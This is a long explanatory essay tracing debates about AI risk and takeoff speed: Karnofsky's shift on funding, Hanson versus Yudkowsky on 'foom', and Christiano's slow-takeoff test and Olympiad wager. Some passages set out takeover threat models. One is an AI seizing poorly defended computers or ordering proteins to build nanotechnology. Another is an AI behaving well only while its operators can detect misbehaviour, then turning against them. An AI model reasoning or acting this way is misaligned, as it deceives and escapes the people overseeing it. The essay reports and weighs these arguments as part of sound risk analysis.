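Karnofsky would have hesitated to fund the institute even if he had accepted its mission. It had few impressive endorsements, and when he heard its best-known supporters, Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, speak at its conferences, they seemed to disagree with its central claims. He had suggested to Tallinn that people with a real insight into AI should be able to produce something useful along the way, such as better speech recognition, but the institute had produced nothing like that. Its staff also claimed unusual insight into rational thinking, but he saw little in their achievements to support this.

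Muehlhauser conceded much of Karnofsky's criticism. He agreed that the institute's arguments were often vague, that it hadn't tried very hard to get endorsements, and that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own rationality. He said it had spent most of its time building a movement because it lacked the money and the mathematicians for a proper research team. He rejected the idea of selling inventions, which he thought would distract from the research. Karnofsky had also complained about a theft, and Muehlhauser explained that two former employees had stolen $118,000 in 2009. The institute had won judgments for the full amount but had so far recovered only several thousand dollars.

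Karnofsky rejected the argument that the institute deserved money if there was "even a chance" of success, which he saw as another Pascal's mugging. He thought preventing global catastrophes was a promising cause, but he didn't think a donor should support an organisation just because nobody else was working on the problem. He suggested putting the money in a fund reserved for existential risk and waiting for better opportunities. Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it.

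### The meeting of January 2014

Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky met on 16 January 2014 to find out where they still disagreed. They misunderstood each other at first because Karnofsky thought "existential risk" meant an event that would kill everyone more or less immediately, while the other two used Bostrom's broader definition. Clearing this up took about nine pages of the transcript, according to MIRI's *Existential Risk Strategy Conversation with Holden Karnofsky* (2014), a summary that Karnofsky wrote and the others edited.

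Karnofsky drew pie charts of the risks from bioterrorism and climate change, with a thin slice for extinction and the rest for lesser catastrophes. He thought progress since the Industrial Revolution was unusual and poorly understood, and that any disaster of unprecedented size might end it for good, so he saw little point in separating disasters that could kill everyone from those that couldn't. Yudkowsky answered that an event with a 90% chance of destroying humanity's future is 90 times as bad as one with a 1% chance. Karnofsky accepted the arithmetic but didn't think anyone could estimate the sizes of the slices accurately enough to use it.

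Karnofsky's main complaint about Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" was that people kept citing it as proof that existential risk should come first, although it doesn't address whether the problem is neglected. Bostrom tries to show how much a reduction in risk is worth, but not how far the next dollar would reduce it. If other donors have already paid for the most useful work, that dollar might do more good against malaria. Yudkowsky agreed, and guessed that AI research could absorb perhaps $10 million a year before other work, such as defences against engineered viruses, began to look more urgent. He reread the essay and found nothing wrong in it, but he could see why they might all now wish it had included a warning on this point.

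Karnofsky also doubted that the value of future lives could be added up without limit. He compared the world to a beautiful painting with some dirt on it, where the dirt was present suffering. He very much wanted to clean off the dirt, but he wasn't sure that making the painting bigger would keep making it better.

They then discussed what to do when two views of the world both seem plausible but one promises far more good. Suppose a donor with $1 million knows that spending it on malaria nets would save 200 lives. She is 90% confident that nobody can influence the far future, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the same money, spent on AI risk, would save 10 million future lives. If she maximizes expected value, she gives all the money to AI risk, because that saves an expected one million lives rather than 200. If she divides the money according to her confidence in each view, she gives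 $900,000 to malaria nets. Karnofsky leaned towards dividing it, because he didn't want one view to dominate just because it contained a bigger made-up number.

Yudkowsky objected that people who reasoned this way could do a lot of harm. He imagined a lottery ticket that pays its buyer $1 but has a 1 in 100,000 chance of costing someone else $1 million. Each ticket does $10 of harm on average, yet people who gave the rare outcome little weight would all buy one. Karnofsky replied that he treated well-established probabilities differently from guesses, and that he was willing to base decisions on the numbers when he understood where they came from.

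All three agreed that multiplying huge utilities by small probabilities was not the best approach, though every explicit alternative they discussed seemed to have problems too. Yudkowsky considered the danger from AI more likely than not, while Karnofsky thought advanced AI was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. Karnofsky said this difference might explain their whole disagreement.

By then he thought there was "not nearly enough funding" for work on existential risks. He expected to fund some of this work, and said that Good Ventures, the foundation he advised, had more than enough money to make a start. So his later change of mind was mainly about AI.

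### What changed his mind

In 2012 Karnofsky assumed that any important subject would have recognised experts. Since AI experts hadn't endorsed the institute's arguments, he supposed they knew what was wrong with the arguments and weren't bothering to say so. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the subject, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, and didn't necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss the danger.

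The reception of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 made a bigger difference. Karnofsky had skimmed the book before it came out and thought it made much the same case as MIRI, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it won a lot of favourable attention, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, agreed that giving AI the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky found the published criticisms weak. None of the AI researchers he read used an argument like his own about tools and agents, which made him doubt that such an argument could explain their earlier silence.

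Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in January 2014 but paused the work to wait for a conference on the subject in early 2015, to which it sent representatives. The open letter that the Future of Life Institute published afterward was too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, and Karnofsky didn't treat it as one. But reports from the conference convinced him that the experts had no strong unstated counterarguments. He concluded that no existing field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about the problem more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

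This removed a reason for doubting the danger but didn't show that the danger is real. Suppose someone starts with even odds that the institute's arguments are sound, and believes that experts are nine times as likely to stay silent if the arguments are bad as if they are sound. The experts' silence lowers the probability that the arguments are sound to 10%. If the person then learns that the experts were silent because they had never examined the arguments, the probability returns to 50%, and only the arguments themselves can raise it further.

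Some of Karnofsky's other reasons bore directly on his objections. Deep learning was advancing quickly, as was reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions. Reinforcement learning seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning produced systems whose reasoning people could hardly inspect, although he had expected a tool to show its reasoning. He had considered both possibilities in 2012 but thought them unlikely. During 2015 he also came to think that AI might transform the world sooner than he had expected, which would leave less time for better tools to make early research obsolete.

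Karnofsky became less suspicious of speculative work in general. In the history of philanthropy and science, he found more successes than he expected that began with reasoning about the future rather than repeated trial and error. He was struck by the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who used fairly simple logic to reach conclusions that shocked many people, and supported equal rights for women and the abolition of slavery. Karnofsky knew that historians remember the successes, but he didn't think this explained everything he had found.

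He also came to think better of the people involved. MIRI had become better organised, and the 2014 conversation helped persuade him that its staff, unlike many of its supporters, generally expected to defend probabilities of at least 1% or 10% for the scenarios that worried them. By then he was sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he acknowledged that his changing social circle had played a part, though he thought it was a minor one.

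The new evidence didn't convince Karnofsky of the argument from astronomical stakes. In 2016 he still rejected the claim that anyone who cares about future generations would be irrational to give to GiveWell's top charities, and he thought people with little time to investigate had good reason to prefer those charities.

### Funding the cause

Just as Karnofsky became convinced of AI risk, Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute in 2015 made him wonder whether the problem was still neglected. Open Philanthropy closely reviewed the research proposals the gift had attracted and decided to add its own money. It then hired Daniel Dewey, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, to survey the whole field.

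In 2016 Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025) gave about $5.5 million to start a research centre under Russell at Berkeley. It also gave MIRI $500,000, despite strong reservations about MIRI's technical research. The next year it gave OpenAI $30 million, and Karnofsky took a seat on OpenAI's board.

These early grants fit the distinction Karnofsky had made in 2012 between a promising cause and the organisation working on it. He had told donors to wait for better opportunities, and most of this money went to groups founded after he wrote that. The OpenAI grant also shows why Amodei's remark about the bomb was hard to answer. The grant bought some influence over how a leading laboratory handled safety, but it also supported an organisation that went on to build much more powerful AI.

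### Tools and agents now

One respondent to the Effective Altruism Forum question *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* judged both sides "fairly wrong". The respondent thought AI had become far more general than Karnofsky's side expected but, surprisingly, remained "extremely non-agentic". That last claim is out of date, since companies now widely use AI agents that write and run code, operate websites and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

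For a few years, Karnofsky's prediction looked quite good. Large language models are first trained to predict text from a huge collection of human writing, and the first popular chatbots mostly answered questions. But developers then built agents in much the way Tallinn had described in 2011. They run the model in a loop, each time carrying out the action it proposes, showing it the result and asking for the next action. Karnofsky had thought that no reasonable person would be tempted to do this with a powerful AI. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser were right that people would be tempted, because agents are more useful and checking every step takes time.

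Yudkowsky's account of how to make either kind of AI safe fits modern systems less well. He imagined specialists examining the mathematics of a design to work out what it would do. But developers train modern systems on data and rewards, and nobody can work out a system's goals by inspecting the billions of numbers that result.

Users can still make an agent work much like the tool Karnofsky described. Many agents can be told to ask for permission before they delete a file or spend money, and a cautious user can require approval for every action. How much safety this adds depends on whether the user understands what the agent is proposing and has time to consider it. Yudkowsky said in 2012 that he had not yet managed to answer a similar question precisely.

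## Why did Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about how suddenly AI would overtake people?

Karnofsky thought research on Friendly AI would go out of date unless powerful AI arrived suddenly. In late 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued about whether AI would arrive suddenly. Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that somebody should be working out how to make it friendly. But Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He thought Yudkowsky put the chance above 10%.

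### Good's intelligence explosion

The basic argument for a sudden takeoff comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he imagined a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

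I. J. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, although he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. His argument that such a machine could design even better ones leaves open how long each redesign would take and whether other people's machines would keep up.

### Fast or local?

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated these questions on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, with guest posts from Carl Shulman and the economist James Miller. Yudkowsky expected what he called a "foom", in which an AI would become far smarter than anything else on Earth within weeks or hours. Most critics doubted that this would happen so fast, but Hanson mainly doubted that the change would be local, with one project improving rapidly while the rest of the world barely changed.

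Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson's view as one of gradual revolution, in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries. That is how he thought innovation works, but he forecast very rapid change. He saw long-run history as steady growth with a few sudden jumps to a faster rate. The jumps came with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. He said farming alone raised the growth rate about a hundredfold.

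Hanson guessed from this pattern that another jump might already be overdue. The jump would take a few years at most, and afterwards the world economy would double every week to every month. An economy growing 4% a year doubles in about 18 years, so growth would have to become roughly 200 to 900 times faster. He put the chance that the pattern would fail at between a quarter and a half.

Such a jump would hardly seem gradual to anyone living through it, but Hanson expected many people to share in it, as they had with farming and industry. Britain industrialised first and dominated the world for a time, but other countries were not as helpless against it as chimpanzees are against humans.

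### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky expected AI to break these trends because it would change what had produced them. Evolution built human brains, and people used them to invent science, but science hasn't redesigned the brain, so a modern engineer's is much the same as an early farmer's. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving the intelligence it uses to make further improvements.

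He compared this to a bond that pays $10 a year. If the owner spends the interest, she receives $100 over ten years and $200 over twenty. If she instead uses the interest to buy more bonds, each payment makes the next one larger, and her wealth grows exponentially.

Yudkowsky knew that a loop like this can stop producing improvements. Compilers translate code into instructions a computer can run, and some also make the code faster. Suppose one of these runs on itself and becomes 20% faster, then uses the time saved to look for more improvements. On Yudkowsky's simple assumptions, the total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8%, and never passes 25%. He also discussed EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could revise its own rules of thumb, including its rules for revising rules. It became champion at a war game called Traveller without ever playing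 a human beforehand, but eventually its improvements stopped leading to new ones.

Yudkowsky's example of a self-sustaining loop was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built from layers of uranium and graphite in a Chicago squash court in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that may split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one further split on average, the reaction dies away. With the 57th layer in place and the control rods withdrawn, the average reached 1.0006, and the radiation doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought an AI might cross a similar threshold when each improvement led, on average, to more than one other, and that it would look unimpressive just below that threshold.

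Yudkowsky also thought a few deep insights could produce most of the progress in AI. Calculus made many physics problems easier at once, and a discovery about how thinking works might do the same for building minds. His evidence was human evolution. Our brains are only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, yet our abilities are far beyond those of chimpanzees. Evolution got that far by blind trial and error, with no sign that each step was harder than the last. He expected an AI that understood what it was doing to find improvements much faster. This is a single case, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and evolution works very differently from an engineer.

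Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting one project to win were more practical. He argued that humans couldn't install an AI's better way of thinking in their own heads. The AI might also take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or order custom proteins online and use them to start building nanotechnology. If its goals took no account of people, it would then choose between trading with humanity and taking everything. Yudkowsky illustrated this choice with payoffs of 10 for trading and 1,000 for taking everything.

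### Hanson's case

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that wants money from investors. It plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, and to keep them secret until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real example Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed an audience of computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson thought this happened because good tools need a few big ideas and thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse doesn't design better mice, and that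 the outcome might have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

Hanson compared minds to tools and cities. In a 2010 post, he imagined someone discovering a deep theory of cities and using it to design a city so productive that its owners could conquer everyone else. He argued that nobody worries about this because a city works well only if people get many details right. He saw no reason to expect more from a theory of minds.

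Hanson also argued that humans had left chimpanzees so far behind because chimpanzees couldn't copy what humans discovered. People could copy farming and industry from their neighbours, so the pioneers' lead was much smaller. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on suppliers all help rivals keep up, and Hanson advised anyone who feared a single winner to encourage such things. He warned that treating a new technology as a war could start one, because each side would stop sharing once it expected the other to fight.

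Yudkowsky accepted most of this for technologies in which progress is fairly steep, but he thought AI would advance in sudden jumps. He argued that however much the projects had shared, one of them would make the next discovery first, and that discovery might be enough to let it take over the world.

They also disagreed about what past growth showed. Hanson argued that if changes to the process of improvement matter most, human culture should have sped up growth far more than farming or industry did, but he thought the three jumps were about the same size. Yudkowsky answered that growth in population or output is a poor measure of how fast designs are improving. For example, a new breed of wolf that hunts better but eats more may leave fewer wolves. He also didn't think his theory was precise enough to predict growth rates. In an earlier exchange, Hanson had asked why anyone should worry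 that the next such change would cause a speed-up if past ones hadn't reliably done so.

That question was fair, because Yudkowsky's theory could fit almost any past. But Hanson's pattern rested on only four jumps, and the first brains and the first factories may not belong in the same series. The blogger at Econlib (2013) agreed with Hanson that superintelligence would arrive gradually, if at all, but was surprised that Hanson found superintelligence plausible.

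### Copies of human brains

Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be emulations, software copies of particular human brains. He guessed that these were two to six decades away, and that programmers would need longer to write an AI by hand. According to Haggstrom (2013), Hanson foresaw cheap copies of human minds transforming the labour market, while Yudkowsky gave more weight to the possibility that an AI could take over the world within weeks or hours.

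In Hanson's scenario, dozens of groups would try to build an emulation once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. He couldn't see how the leader would be much more than a year ahead. Competition would then make copies of the emulation cheaper, and their owners would grow rich without ruling everyone else.

Shulman thought emulations could produce a takeover too. The first group to develop them could choose loyal experts, copy them into a workforce of millions, and have them improve emulations at high speed. He argued that no American or Chinese president who understood this would leave the technology to a private firm. Miller added that both countries' militaries might rush even if they would prefer to go slowly.

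Hanson doubted that copies of the same person would stay loyal to one another, since even twins fight. Shulman then pointed out that in Hanson's own scenario, owners would regularly delete millions of copies whose skills were out of date. He argued that if the copies accepted this, a government could control them well enough to conquer the world, and if they didn't, they would probably seize their owners' wealth. Hanson replied that people in poor societies had often accepted early death, and that owners could prevent revolts by fairly ordinary means, such as hiring only copies with a peaceful record. He saw no reason why such measures should lead to a world dictatorship.

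Shulman's argument means that a sudden, local takeover doesn't require an AI that rewrites its own code. A lead of some months might be enough if the AI is cheap to copy. Hanson's best defence is that secrets leak, but a determined government could reduce the leaks.

### Do the returns rise or fall?

In June 2011, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky argued that they would, and Hanson argued that they would not. Hanson wrote that the key issue was the size and power of undiscovered insights about thinking. A large enough insight might let an AI find more of them faster than all other researchers combined, but Hanson thought nearly all undiscovered insights would be small.

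Yudkowsky tried to make the question more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), which treats an intelligence explosion as growth through "cognitive reinvestment". A system uses its thinking to improve its ability to think, and everything depends on how much it gains each time. In 2008 he had expressed the idea as an equation:

d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*)

Here *y* is the system's ability, and how fast it improves depends on its current ability. He didn't think solving such an equation would describe a real AI, but simple versions show why the question matters.

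Suppose *y* starts at 1 and at first grows by 10% a month. Returns are falling if doubling *y* less than doubles the pace of improvement, steady if it exactly doubles the pace, and rising if it more than doubles the pace. The table compares a leader with a rival who starts a month later.

| Returns | Improvement per month | Leader after 9.9 months | Rival at the same moment | Leader's advantage |
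|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.1 × √*y* | 2.24 | 2.09 | 7% |
| Steady | 0.1 × *y* | 2.69 | 2.44 | 11% |
| Rising | 0.1 × *y*² | 100 | 9.1 | 11 times as able |

With rising returns, the equation gives the AI infinite ability at ten months. This is impossible, so a real AI must at some point run short of computing power, experiments or good ideas, but the leader may already be far ahead by then. With falling returns, the leader still becomes 16 times as able within five years, but the rival is never far behind.

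Leaks help rivals keep up only if they happen quickly enough. A rival who copies each of the leader's discoveries a month late is in the position shown in the table. One who copies them a day late would reach 75 when the leader reached 100, even with rising returns. So even if Hanson is right that secrets always leak, one project could still win by improving faster than its secrets leaked.

Yudkowsky looked to human evolution, the progress of chess programs and the falling cost of computing for evidence about returns on cognitive investment. He thought the evidence favoured an intelligence explosion, but he called the subject an open problem and wanted both sides to say which growth curves they thought were inconsistent with history.

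Hanson's next reply was "I Still Don't Get Foom" (2014), a response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He denied that there was any single quantity like *y* for a project to increase. He argued that "intelligence" is just our name for being good at many mental tasks, and that ability at each one has to be improved separately. He compared a project that invents superintelligence to a medieval blacksmith who forges "an industry" and threatens the town with it, when industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places.

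### Why speed affected priorities

If Yudkowsky was right, nobody would get a chance to correct the first powerful AI's goals, so a few theorists who worked on the problem early might matter more than everyone who came later. This was the argument for funding a small institute to study Friendliness long before anybody could build such an AI.

If Hanson was right, faulty AI systems would do lesser harm before any could do irreparable harm. Customers could stop buying them, courts could award damages, and governments could pass laws. Later researchers would have real systems to study and more money, and might have little use for theories from 2008. A donor might do better to save their money until then.

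Suppose that every sudden takeoff would end in disaster, and that early research could prevent one such disaster in a hundred. If the chance of a sudden takeoff is 10%, the research cuts the overall risk by 0.1 percentage points. If the chance is 1%, it cuts the risk by 0.01 points, as much as the billion-dollar programme in the first section does. Someone who counts 10¹⁶ future lives would therefore support the research under either estimate. The tenfold difference matters more to a donor choosing between this research and another way of protecting the future, such as preparing for pandemics.

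### How their predictions have fared

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed building a machine as intelligent as a person either by writing the program by hand or by copying a brain. Deep learning, in which a large artificial neural network learns from data, is a third method.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about how simple and general the method would be. The same language model can translate, answer legal questions and write software, although nobody built a separate part for each task. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero was an early sign of this. In 2017 it learned Go from the rules alone and within days was beating the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky said this favoured his side of the debate. Hanson answered that success at one board game was weak evidence about general intelligence, but language models have made that reply harder to defend.

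Language models don't entirely refute Hanson's view, though. Much of what they can do comes from knowledge that millions of people wrote down over centuries, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to a lone program that discovers everything for itself. In 2008 he suggested that answering encyclopedia questions might be the best weak ability for AI to start with, but he stressed that nobody knew.

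Hanson has also been right so far that no small project would suddenly leave the rest behind. Large companies build the leading systems, and their rivals often match them within months. Researchers change jobs, ideas spread, and some companies let anyone download their models. But the brain emulations he expected are still far off. Scientists completed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain only in 2024. The earliest date in his range was 2028, so his timing could still prove right, but highly general AI has come first by another route. The world economy also hasn't begun to double every month.

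Yudkowsky's case centres on a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, and nobody has fully tested it. AI now does a growing share of the work of building its successors, but people still direct that work. Paul Christiano expected this kind of gradual acceleration, and measurements from 2025 and 2026 show faster progress without a leap from weakness to dominance.

In 2021, Yudkowsky judged that reality had turned out even further from Hanson's view than his own position was, because systems like GPT-3 did so many things with such a simple design. He admitted in 2023 that GPT-4 was somewhat smarter than he had expected the technology to become. That is a problem for his original argument, because human engineers got this far mostly by building larger networks, without an AI that redesigned itself. In *3rd discussion*, a critic argues that Yudkowsky relied on one powerful abstraction,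 which becomes much messier in the real world, and so overlooked the period in which people could learn and prepare.

Hanson still considered a foom unlikely in 2023, but he doesn't expect people to stay in charge forever. According to Hanania, in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, Hanson predicts that artificial life will eventually take over the Earth and will probably have values very different from ours.

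## Would a gradual takeoff be visible in advance, and what does recent evidence show?

Paul Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that AI will probably become far more capable than people, but he expects weaker AI systems to transform the world economy first, as he argued in a February 2018 essay while working at OpenAI. If he is right, everyone will be able to see for a few years that something extraordinary is happening, whereas if Yudkowsky is right, the economy may look ordinary until shortly before an AI takes control.

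### Christiano's test

Christiano expected what he called a "slow takeoff" and proposed a test for it. World output would have to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. The four years have to end before the one-year doubling starts, because otherwise any economy that doubled in a year would meet the test. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

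To double in *n* years, output must grow by an average of 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year:

| Time to double | Average growth per year |
|---|---|
| 20 years, roughly the present pace | 3.5% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

So even a "slow" takeoff means growth at more than five times today's rate. AI Impacts, which studies past technologies to help forecast AI, lists Bostrom's definitions, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and a moderate one months or years. By these definitions, Christiano expects a moderate takeoff.

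His kind of slow takeoff also brings bigger changes earlier. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence will arrive in 2040. The one who believes in a slow takeoff expects AI to have doubled the economy between 2035 and 2039, while the other expects 2039 to look much like today. Yudkowsky thought this comparison misleading, because people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect superintelligence to arrive later, and so expect the big changes later too.

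The warning could still be short. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* treats the economy as human output plus AI output and supposes that AI output triples every year. If AI output starts at 1.4% of human output and human output grows by 3% a year, total output more than doubles over the first four years, growing by about 6%, 11%, 24% and 54%. It then grows by 102% in the fifth. This economy passes Christiano's test, but it takes only three years to go from 11% growth, which people might mistake for a boom, to doubling in a year. If AI output grew much faster than threefold a year, the economy would fail the test.

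### The argument of 2021

On 14 September 2021 Yudkowsky wrote a running commentary on Christiano's essay, and the two then argued online. MIRI (2021) published the transcript that November.

Christiano's main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful. Suppose a company can raise $1 billion to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, someone would have had good reason to raise $500 million for an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, because it would have earned six months of enormous profits.

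Yudkowsky agreed that a weaker version nearly always comes first, but he denied that the weaker version has nearly the same effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor became self-sustaining, it was almost self-sustaining but had little practical use. Chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery, by his estimate, but they can't travel a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also knew of no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

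Christiano thought chimpanzees were a poor guide to AI progress because evolution selected for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, so usefulness could jump without a jump in fitness. AI developers try to make every version as useful as they can, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small change to an ape's brain had produced a mind that could do nuclear physics, and an AI developer might come across a similar change.

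Christiano and Yudkowsky also drew different lessons from the history of programs that play the board game Go. Christiano said that individuals and small teams had written the earlier programs, so DeepMind could leap ahead with AlphaGo by spending far more. He expected AI to become an industry with trillions of dollars already invested, where nobody could do the same. Yudkowsky answered that money tends to go in popular directions, while breakthroughs often come from slightly outside them. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who didn't need to outspend everyone working on transport.

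Yudkowsky chose famous leaps as his examples, and he admitted that history may pay too much attention to the interesting cases. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a leap by how many years of ordinary progress it delivers at once. It calls the base rate of large leaps across all technologies extremely low and finds none of the arguments for expecting one in AI convincing, though it considers the question open. A low base rate is a good reason to start closer to Christiano's view, but it is weaker evidence about a technology that could speed up its own development, since most technologies can't.

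Yudkowsky argues that an AI could turn against its operators with little warning even without a sudden leap in ability. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does has good reason to behave, because its operators would catch it, but it loses that reason once it can hide everything. The operators might see years of good behaviour and take it as proof that their methods worked, until a small improvement let the AI act against them. The conclusion follows if the AI has aims its operators would oppose and can plan around them, but the argument assumes both.

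Christiano made a similar point about self-improvement from the other side of the debate. He argued that AI will be mediocre at improving AI before it is great at it. He imagined AI and people together doubling the pace of the whole field, then doubling it again after six months and again after another three. If the first doubling took a year and each one took half as long as the last, they would all happen within two years. So even smooth acceleration could leave people very little time at the end.

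Another reason Yudkowsky expected the growth figures to stay normal almost to the end was regulation. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but companies would still spend years getting permission to sell it. AI that could build houses cheaply would face the same planning laws as human builders. Christiano said AI could help produce other things with less obstruction, such as factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and he thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

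Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky claimed certainty. According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and the chance of the stranger kind of world Yudkowsky had in mind at 10–20%.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying that events such as AlphaGo had surprised people like him. He offered to bet on almost anything, including AI companies' profits, the size of the field and how often measurable trends would break. Yudkowsky wouldn't bet against most trends, because he also expected them to continue in the short run. He expected business as usual until the world began to end, when it would be too late to collect on a bet.

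Christiano thought in terms of money and growth rates, while Yudkowsky had little interest in economic output and doubted that anyone could measure the overall rate of AI progress. They did have different hunches about whether romantic chatbots would earn $1 billion a year before self-driving cars earned $10 billion, but Yudkowsky thought they were still only sketching what the future might look like.

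Two of Christiano's predictions from that night have since gone badly. He expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose its huge markup as rivals caught up, and its shares to lag behind those of other companies that gained from AI. In 2024 Nvidia became the world's most valuable company. Yudkowsky had made no prediction, so he doesn't deserve credit for this outcome, but the case shows that a leader can keep its advantage even when rivals have a strong incentive to catch up.

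Christiano also guessed that Codex, OpenAI's new coding model, would soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. A product that earned $10 million in 2022 and doubled its revenue each year would have earned $80 million in 2025. By the end of that year, the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code were each earning revenue at a rate of about $1 billion a year. Christiano was right that weak coding assistants would come first and gradually improve, but their revenue grew far faster than he expected. Yudkowsky had said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated product like Codex.

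### The Olympiad wager

In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky finally found a question on which they gave different odds: whether an AI would win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* set out the terms, which required the AI to exist before the contest and work within its time limits. Christiano put the chance at 8%. Yudkowsky had put it at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, for which Yudkowsky gave no figure.

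Yudkowsky and Christiano staked reputation instead of money. Yudkowsky had thought a gold medal twice as likely as Christiano had, so a gold would count in his favour by 2 to 1. No gold would count in Christiano's favour by only about 1.1 to 1, because he had given that outcome a probability of 0.92 and Yudkowsky had given it 0.84. Christiano first suggested that readers adjust their trust in the two men by these ratios, but he dropped the suggestion after a commenter objected that neither had spent much effort on the question.

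On 19 July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had reached gold-medal standard on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison (2025), *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the model had two sessions of four and a half hours, with no tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Google DeepMind announced a gold-medal result two days later. Both systems solved five of the six problems, earning 35 of 42 points, the minimum for gold.

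Christiano had said he would concede if there was a credible announcement that an AI built before 15 July had earned gold with complete solutions, according to a mirror of the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market resolved yes, and he confirmed the result. Neither system solved problem 6, the hardest under his rule. DeepMind had solved problem 6 in 2024, but the hardest under his rule that year was problem 3, because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

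Christiano had also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of AI transforming the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The second change is consistent only if he considered a gold about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff was coming as if it wasn't. Given his overall probability of 8% for a gold, that implies roughly 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if it wasn't. He thought a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on how much engineering effort people put in than on the steady growth of AI models.

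He also said that a surprise in theorem proving would be weak evidence about whether progress is smooth in crowded fields, because companies had invested little in getting AI to prove theorems. He added that there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, that theorem proving has little economic value, and that his bet rested on a hunch about a field in which he had never worked.

The result is better evidence that AI is advancing quickly than that it advances in leaps. In 2024 DeepMind's systems had already scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on some problems and needed people to translate the problems into formal language. The scores rose incrementally, much as Christiano would have predicted, though he would have expected the rise to take longer. The method changed more abruptly, from specialised provers to a general language model. One commenter on the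 wager suspected that people had confused a late takeoff with a smooth one because Christiano expected both.

### A model of self-improving software

Tom Davidson of Forethought and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that AI could speed up its own development without new hardware, which they called a software intelligence explosion. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers, who improve the software further. But ideas also become harder to find. Progress speeds up or fades depending on which effect is stronger. The returns to research effort, or *r*, measure this balance.

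In the simplest version, *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research, computing power stays fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. Each later doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 |
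| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
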